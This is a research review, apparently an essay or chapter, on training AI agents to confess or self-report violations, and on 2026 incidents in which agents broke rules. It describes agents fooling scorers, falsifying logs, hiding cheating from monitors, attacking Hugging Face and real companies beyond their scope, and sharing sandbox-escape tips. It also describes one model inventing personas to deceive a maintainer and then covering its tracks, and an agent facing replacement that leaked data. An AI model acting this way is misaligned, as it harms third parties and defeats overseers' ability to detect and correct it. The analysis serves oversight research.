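Anagnou and Salge object that experiments like these reveal little about the norms that language models would form by themselves. The experimenters design the simulated world and usually tell the agents what to want, so the results may largely follow from the payoffs. Real agents often have vaguer goals. A firm might tell its purchasing agent to get a good deal, while the agent's training also inclines it to help the seller, and nobody scores it on either aim. Researchers can't predict from a game with points which aim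 the agent would put first.

The objection is strongest against the findings about Anchor, because the agent's profile asked for conflict and the agent then pursued it. Wording also mattered greatly in Rehm's experiment, where a single sentence of framing changed the agents' rate of self-removal from 2.5% to 91%.

The objection that the agents were given their goal is weaker against Ye and Steinhardt's main finding. Their good and bad agents had the same goal and rules, and differed only in whether they had trained on good or bad examples from unrelated fields. The instruction to maximise engagement can explain why removing a rival was useful, but not why one group filed so many more false reports than the other. The goal is also realistic, because a company that deploys a marketing agent will probably tell it to maximise something similar.

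Some evidence suggests that models also act as if they care how others react. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2026 study by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models were more likely to vote with the majority under social pressure, such as when the ballot was public or when they would have to keep working with the others. No points depended on the vote. If this holds in groups of real agents, mild disapproval might influence some models even without a system of penalties.

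Anagnou and Salge propose testing whether sanctions maintain a norm by taking away the agents' ability to reward or punish each other and seeing whether their behaviour changes. They add that researchers should measure what agents do rather than what they say, since a model may apologise after a sanction and then carry on as before. In Ye and Steinhardt's environments, this would mean comparing how often the same good and bad agents break the rules when reports can get them removed and when reports have no effect. To find out how much the supplied goals matter, researchers could then repeat the comparison without telling the agents to maximise anything.

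## Training AI models to report their own violations

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents reported each other. Developers can also train a model to report itself, but ordinary training discourages this because a model that admits to cheating on a task loses the reward for the task. One solution is to reward the report separately. Suppose a model cheats on a coding test and earns 1 point because the grader doesn't notice. If it then admits the cheating, it keeps that point and earns another for honesty. This makes r, the penalty for admitting a violation in the reporting inequality, negative.

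A model earns the same extra point for truthfully reporting that it followed the rules as for confessing that it broke them, so it gains nothing by cheating just to confess. But the extra point doesn't discourage cheating, because a model that confesses keeps whatever it gained by cheating. A developer who mainly wants to find out what a model does may accept this.

### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, then asks for a report on that answer. The report has three parts:

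- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
- an assessment of whether it followed each one
- any ambiguities or difficult judgements that came up

During training, a separate model grades the report on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and how well it covers the uncertainties. This grade affects only the reward for the report. The reward for the answer comes from a different grader and doesn't depend on what the model confesses.

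In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but these labels didn't match the real counts and could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model said it had not followed the instruction and that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke violations, such as cheating and ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all runs. The share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of the runs, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. According to OpenAI, almost all the unconfessed violations came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the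 model failed to recognise its mistake.

### What the training changes

A high confession rate doesn't show how much of the honesty came from the training. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that the behaviour broke a specific instruction and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had happened.

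This is a useful improvement, but it may reflect more thorough reports rather than a greater willingness to admit violations. The tests gave the model reasons to break rules, but not necessarily to lie about it afterwards. A better test of honesty would use models that give false confessions before the training.

Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it was trying to keep its score down. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. But the reason for a wrong answer distinguishes cheating from an honest error, so a confession that omits the reason may be accurate and still miss the violation.

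In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) tested a model that lied when questioned. They trained it to admit factual errors and then asked it about hidden objectives. Its answers identified these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the answers revealed with the share of such admissions that were true, and a perfect score is 1. Training a model to admit factual errors can therefore also make it more honest about its hidden objectives.

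After this training, the model makes more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in the training examples, a side effect that Chaurasia, Tan and Li examine in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*. In the examples, the model's first answer is a lie half of the time, and its second answer says truthfully whether it lied. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this problem by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its normal work, so training the reporter can't change how the model does that work.

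### How many confessions are true

Even when a model is very honest, many of its confessions can be false if violations are rare. Suppose 5% of 10,000 runs contain a violation, and the model confesses to 90% of those violations but also confesses in 2% of clean runs. It would make 450 true confessions and 190 false ones, so about 30% of its confessions would be false.

| | Confession | No confession | Total |
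|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean run | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

Of the 640 confessions, 450 (about 70%) are true. If the model were just as honest but broke the rules in only 1% of runs, only 31% of its confessions would be true.

If a developer punished every confession in the first example, about 30% of the punished runs would therefore be clean. Confessions are more useful for deciding which runs to check. The developer would find 90% of the violations by examining the 640 runs with confessions instead of all 10,000. The absence of a confession would also be fairly reassuring, since only about 0.5% of those runs contain a violation.

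### Reporting through a tool

A confession comes after the answer, which may be too late if an agent has already sent an email or a payment. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report a violation while committing it. They set up 45 artificial work environments and told agents to pursue a hidden goal alongside the user's task. Wherever an agent took a step towards the hidden goal, they inserted a call to a reporting tool into the record of the run. They then trained each model to imitate about 400 pairs of examples, which taught it to report covert misbehaviour but not ordinary work.

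The tests used 15 environments that the models had not seen, including programming, system administration and office work. The runs were about twice as long as those in training. The table shows how often an agent achieved its hidden goal undetected.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The agents made almost no false reports. Lee and colleagues compared self-reports with separate monitoring models, which missed more attacks even though they were allowed to flag 5% of clean runs. At that rate, the example of 10,000 runs would produce 475 false alarms. The monitors missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents self-reported. Self-reports were especially useful when each step looked innocent, such as when an agent kept choosing a particular airline's expensive flights.

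The agents in these tests had instructions to misbehave, which makes a violation easier for them to recognise. Lee and colleagues also tried a scenario without such instructions, in which an agent managing a company's email discovers that an executive wants to replace it. The training still increased reporting, and more training examples increased it further. In one run, the agent sent confidential information to a competitor and then reported itself.

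Reporting through a tool differs from confessing in several ways:

| | Confession | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the answer, when somebody asks | During the violation, without a request |
| Training | A separate reward for honesty | Imitation of examples |
| Scope | Every instruction that the model lists | Covert pursuit of a hidden goal |
| Extra output | A full report on each answer | A tool call when something is wrong |

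The error rates aren't comparable because the models and tasks differed. The methods could be used together, so that tool reports stop an agent early and confessions catch violations it didn't report at the time. Neither the tool nor a monitor was reliable when Lee and colleagues looked for weaknesses, but the two worked better together.

Giving models a reporting tool isn't enough without training them to report their violations. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting themselves to an AI or human monitor. When using the tool was optional, the models made about 16 reports for every 100 violations that a separate judge found. When the instructions said that the model's evaluation depended on using the tool, they made 147 reports for every 100 violations.

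No model reported a serious violation as serious. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported a violation that the judge had rated highly severe, but called it minor. Models also preferred the AI monitor or a junior human reviewer to a senior one, and almost never chose the most senior. If agents choose who receives their reports, the most serious cases may go to the least demanding verifier.

### When penalties teach concealment

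Reporting a violation doesn't stop a model from committing another. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* observes that models act embarrassed when someone points out their misconduct, then repeat it. Developers may therefore want to penalise violations as well, but training then favours violations that the monitor misses.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After limited training, the model was more capable and better behaved. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intention to do so in its written reasoning, as Hochberg explains in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026).

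Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to work out when this should happen. Suppose completing a task earns 1 point, the effort of honest work subtracts 0.2, cheating subtracts 0.05 and concealing it subtracts another 0.1. A monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and an agent it catches earns nothing for the task.

| Action | Task the agent can solve | Impossible task |
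|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.80 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Concealed cheating has a higher expected reward than open cheating because concealment reduces the expected penalty by 0.5 and lowers the reward by only 0.1. The agent still works honestly when it estimates a high chance of solving the task. But if it estimates more than a 31% chance that the task is impossible, concealed cheating has the highest expected reward.

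An extra fine of 2 points for each cheat the monitor catches would be just enough to make concealed cheating unprofitable here. If the monitor caught only 10% of concealed cheating, the fine would have to exceed 7.5 points. The developer can't tell from the monitor's results how large the fine must be, because they don't show how much cheating it missed.

Hochberg suggests also rewarding agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 made such a report about Vaid's faulty test without any such reward. In the example, a reward of 0.6 makes reporting better for the agent than concealed cheating. But if no reports are checked, reporting is also better for the agent than honest work when it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the task is impossible, so it would give up on some tasks it could have solved. If the developer checks about 12% of the reports and gives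 no reward for false ones, the agent gives up only where it would otherwise have cheated.

When the reward for reporting is introduced may also matter. When Hochberg simulated a small neural network, adding the reward at the same time as the penalty often failed to replace concealed cheating with reports. Rewarding reports from the start of training worked in nearly all runs.

Penalties don't always teach models to hide misconduct. Hochberg cites a study in which models that faced an inaccurate lie detector evaded it and deceived in over 85% of their responses, while models that faced a more accurate one answered honestly. In another study, penalising obvious cheating prevented both the cheating and the wider misconduct it had led to.

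Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models were rewarded for passing a visible test of their code but penalised if a probe of their internal activity suggested deception. With the strongest penalty, 14% of runs produced code that did far better on the visible test than on the full set of tests, compared with 72% of 29 similar runs without a penalty. But 75 of the 119 penalised runs that the probe rated as clean still had a gap of more than 10 percentage points between the two test results.

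According to Hochberg, OpenAI says it leaves a model's reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a run because changing it could lead the model to conceal misbehaviour. Confessions need similar protection. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalised models for mentioning in their answers that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Punishing admissions could therefore remove evidence of cheating from both the answers and the reasoning.

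A developer can check for concealment by keeping one monitor out of training. If confessions become rarer and that monitor also finds fewer violations, the model is probably breaking fewer rules. If the monitor finds as many violations as before, the model has probably stopped confessing to some of them.

### Violations that the model doesn't notice

A model can't report a violation it isn't aware of. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted snippets of reasoning into three models' reasoning traces. The snippets influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't acknowledge the influence. They may have been unwilling to mention it, or unaware of it.

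Golchin and Wetter interpret the low reporting rates they found as unwillingness, because the models were good at using tools. But a model can know how to use a reporting tool and still not notice a violation, just as a golfer who knows how to add a penalty stroke may not have felt the ball move.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models with rewards that favored bluffing. On one type of logic problem, after a model had learned to give the wrong answer, a probe could still read the right one from its internal activity, so the false answers weren't due to ignorance. This suggests that some violations a model doesn't report may still be detectable from its internal activity.

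Confessions may also omit problems that fit none of the instructions on the list the model works through. Reading the model's reasoning can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. In a preliminary comparison by Barak and colleagues, monitors that saw confessions often did worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. However, many of these tests were about what had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had broken a rule.

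### Fooling the grader

Barak and colleagues argue that a model will usually find it easier to confess honestly than to fool the grader that checks its confession, even though a model that can fool the grader of its work might be able to fool that one too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of cheating successfully. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its grader, and the grader accepts a true one 90% of the time, confessing truthfully earns more. A true confession is easier to get accepted because a model that tampered with a test can show what it did, and the grader has only that one claim to check.

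OpenAI tested this by using the same weak grader for both answers and confessions on the sentence-length task. The model increasingly fooled the grader with false word counts in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

The argument is weaker for subtle violations. Suppose the grader would notice a subtle violation missing from a confession only 2% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it and mark it down 10% of the time. A model that admits a few trivial faults but omits the subtle one would then get full marks 98% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that confesses everything. OpenAI's experiment used word counts, which are easy to explain, so it doesn't show what happens with subtle violations.

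A bonus for admitting serious violations could restore the incentive. In this example it would need to be about 9% of the normal reward. But a bonus also encourages false confessions if the grader can't reliably tell them from true ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments show how a reward for one answer can spread to cases where that answer is wrong. Their models judged whether computer programs were correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward b, because tests can't prove that a program has no faults. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model gave an input that made the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt pays better than a bluff on a buggy program when

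pr/b > 1

A confession has a similar structure, because a model can prove a violation by pointing to it but can't easily prove that there was none. One of the models started with p = 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Across the seven set-ups, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing.

But a larger reward wasn't always better. With a ratio of 2, the two programming models judged correct programs about as well as before training. With a ratio of 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy, even though those false reports earned no reward. Training had made the models more likely to answer "buggy" in general, not just when it was true. A developer should therefore test a self-reporting model on clean runs as carefully as on violations.

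### When a confession exposes a partner

The studies of confessions and self-report tools trained models to report their own actions in tasks without a partner. In a team, an honest report may also reveal what another agent did. No published study seems to have tested whether this training still works when a confession would harm a partner.

Cahyono ran the closest test, questioning GPT-6-Luna agents that had begun to routinely approve each other's work without the required log. After each round, an auditor asked both agents whether the other's full log had arrived. The true answer was always no, but giving it took 10 points from the partner. The agents did not lie in any of their 60 answers, although they had approved work without the log in 50 of the 60 verdicts they gave just before being questioned.

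This is encouraging but limited evidence. The 60 answers came from only ten saved games with one model, which had not received confession training. The auditor asked a direct question, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would volunteer the information. A truthful answer also took points only from the partner, and these agents had no deal to protect each other. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, often denied accepting a secret tool with a partner when the observer couldn't check.

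Separate rewards also protect only the agent that confesses. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for an honest confession, and the developer then takes 1 point from its partner. If the partner is a copy of the same model and both are in training, the gain and loss cancel out. If the partner loses 2 points, training could teach the model to stay silent. To avoid discouraging confessions in a team, the developer would have to ensure that no agent loses reward because of one.

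*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes the opposite, based on the leniency that competition authorities offer cartel members. Only the first agent to report the collusion escapes punishment. Suppose continued collusion is worth 5 points to each of two agents, an agent loses 20 if its partner reports it, and the first to report gets 0. An agent then does better by reporting if it sees more than a 20% chance that its partner will report. However, two copies of one model may each expect the other to stay silent. An agent could also invent a conspiracy to get rid of an honest partner and claim immunity for reporting it, so the scheme needs a verifier to check the logs before anyone loses points.

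## Incidents outside planned experiments

In the studies of confessions and reporting tools, researchers asked the model for a report or gave it a way to make one. During 2026, AI agents also broke rules on real computer systems when nobody had asked them for reports. Investigators have since read many of these agents' logs, which record whether any agent reported a breach, whom it told and how it described its own conduct.

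### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the targets. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the automated scorer. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

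METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that reported these incidents to a human. It found three to six that considered doing so and none that did. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. "We can notify? No user", one wrote in its reasoning. Some posted on the message board instead, including an agent that saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment.

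About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased model, and they were reading the same messages, so the lack of reports is closer to a single observation of how that model behaves when it has no obvious person to tell. If 1,300 agents had each decided independently, finding no reports would suggest that fewer than about one in 430 would report.

A few agents did object. One concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, but didn't alert a human. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but went on using login details it had no right to. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent complied. The agent that vetoed the email appears to have found the login details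 used early in the attack.

The agents were much more open with each other. Several set off false alarms during their experiments and apologised to the board. One admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent. They warned each other about dangerous experiments, told each other to hold off changing shared files, and complained when an agent changed them anyway. In effect, they had a self-officiated community with working self-reports and peer reports, but its norms helped the agents cheat. An agent that admitted a mistake to the board lost little and helped the group, whereas telling OpenAI would probably have ended the project.

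### What the agents wrote about themselves

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents in experiments by Vaid and by Ozer and colleagues reasoned similarly when they cited what their team accepted.

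METR found that they also falsified logs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small tests. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, and they wanted to fool it. OpenAI had set up no such check. Expecting one led these agents to work on concealment instead of working honestly, as Hochberg's model predicts for tasks that an agent thinks are impossible.

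METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, such as harmless-looking descriptions attached to malicious code. It found no agent trying to disguise its written reasoning. However, METR had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the attackers, to read most of the transcripts. These copies tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the copies had lied.

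### Pooled answers on a public wiki

In an earlier incident, agents from OpenAI used DseWiki, a small German site about programming that anyone can edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names. They shared test answers and ways to get around their restrictions. According to the blogger Simon Willison, their tasks seem to have had a time limit, so an answer from another agent saved time.

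Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The agents were therefore fairly open about where they came from, but they didn't stop when people objected. After the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup page. The posts also included advice on hiding from human monitors.

We can't tell from the wiki whether any agent refused to join in. An agent that read the shared answers and decided not to use them would have left no trace there, and neither would one that reported the page to OpenAI. Only OpenAI could look for such agents, because it has the transcripts.

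### Recklessness without concealment

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model was doing an exercise that involved hacking a fictional target. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The models didn't try to conceal what they had done or to coordinate with other agents.

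Anthropic doesn't describe any model alerting a human. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. After accidentally making its task impossible, it tried to abort, but the command didn't work. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and also broke into a stranger's computer that it thought was part of the exercise.

Allowing agents to end broken tasks might have prevented some of the harm. In another incident, an internal research model lost contact with its target and searched for others. Anthropic replayed this run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model always did so within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. Later in the run, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet it could see was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. Hochberg's proposal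 to reward agents for reporting impossible tasks may therefore work best if the agent can report the problem before it looks for alternatives.

The same model eventually recognised a real company and stopped by itself. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as calling this "the behavior we most want to see" in July, while warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. When Anthropic replayed the moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so the warning was justified.

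### Answers that depend on the question

Anthropic also paused copies of the runs at many points and questioned the models. Their answers show what a supervisor might have heard by asking, though the models did not give them during the incidents.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that the permission did not. The internal research model also admitted at least some bias every time someone pointed it out.

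Claude Mythos 5 was less forthcoming. It had published malicious software in a public repository while insisting that its surroundings were simulated. Soon after deciding to publish, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the software, the figure was near zero. Across the run, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when told that its reply was a private note the operators wouldn't read.

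Claude Sonnet 5 had the opposite tendency in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, where it was more truthful when the observer could check the record. Observers may encourage honesty if they can verify the answer but discourage it if they can only disapprove. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

Mythos 5's explanations misled people and software. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept saying that the internet was simulated. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when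 it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. Reading a model's reasoning is often the best way to find out what it intended, but a verifier should also judge the actions without seeing the reasoning.

### Deception in the UK evaluation

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that deceived people more actively. The institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and files that later agents reused.

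In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI doesn't mention any agent that reported this or warned the volunteer, who refused the code anyway.

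The same model concealed its actions here but not in Anthropic's incident. One likely reason is that the UK agent needed a person's approval and then faced an accusation, which gave it a reason to lie. In Anthropic's incidents, no human spoke to the models while they worked, so the absence of concealment is weak evidence that these models would be honest when challenged.

The settings also differed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the exercise's intended scope. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that the people were real. If it thought they were characters in the exercise, lying to them would be more like bluffing in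 a game.

Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes two researchers who interpret the case differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who built the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, is more worried because models from several developers have behaved similarly. Mitchell's explanation fits the hacking attempts better than the lies. AISI never asked for deception, and some agents exceeded their scope even when they had the information to solve the exercise properly.

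### Which cases come to light

None of these incidents came to light because an agent reported it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. At OpenAI, the agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July. The company investigated, wiped an earlier message board and restarted its experiments, but agents had set up new boards by the end of 8 July. TechSpot reports that outside researchers found the wiki posts in late August, about two months after most of the activity had stopped. Anthropic found three of its incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August.

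This way of finding cases makes agents look less honest than they are. When an agent reports a misconfigured test before doing any damage, the test gets fixed and the case seldom makes the news. Suppose 1,000 agents have a chance to do something harmful, and 900 of them stop or tell someone. If the public hears about half of the 100 harmful cases but only 1% of the others, it will know of 50 harmful agents and nine honest ones. Honest agents will seem to make up about 15% of the total when they actually make up 90%.

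METR's result avoids part of this problem, because its transcripts cover nearly all the agents that used the main board, whether or not they joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR didn't study those that never found the board. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the four. This helps show how rare such incidents are, but Anthropic was searching for harmful use of the internet, so the scan doesn't measure how often models reported a problem.

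The companies also decide what outsiders can see. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR had no access to the main model involved, and acknowledged that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, and says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that any important removals are noted in the report. Anthropic assessed its own models, though it published the Mythos 5 transcript and has agreed to let METR investigate.

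Outsiders could study the wiki without anyone's permission, but they saw only what the agents had posted. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers have since found signs of similar activity on at least 14 websites. Much of this is unconfirmed, and the volunteers usually can't tell who ran the agents. By early September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and had promised a framework for disclosing such events.

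### What the incidents can and cannot test

The incidents support several experimental findings. Impossible tasks encouraged cheating, as the faulty tests did in Vaid's experiments. Agents rarely confronted each other, as in Ozer and colleagues' study, and in METR's transcripts they never reported through an outside channel. Reminders lost their effect quickly. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and restated which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Köbis and colleagues similarly found that a ban on cheating worked best at the end of the instructions.

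Some of the agents' behaviour does not fit the theory of self-interested players well. Agents on the OpenAI board often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to run experiments for the group. METR noticed no free-riding. A designer who relied only on individual rewards to keep such agents honest could miss their willingness to make sacrifices for each other.

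Researchers can recreate an incident as an experiment to get a comparison that the incident lacks. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a model it had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This suggests training matters, although a model might behave differently among hundreds of active agents.

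The incidents can't show whether penalties deter agents or whether training in self-reporting would have helped, because nobody varied the penalties or the training. They also reveal little about false reports. The agents on OpenAI's board all worked for one company and shared an interest in fooling the scorer, so they had little to gain from getting each other removed, unlike Ye and Steinhardt's competing agents. Agents with different owners might have stronger reasons both to expose each other's breaches and to invent them.
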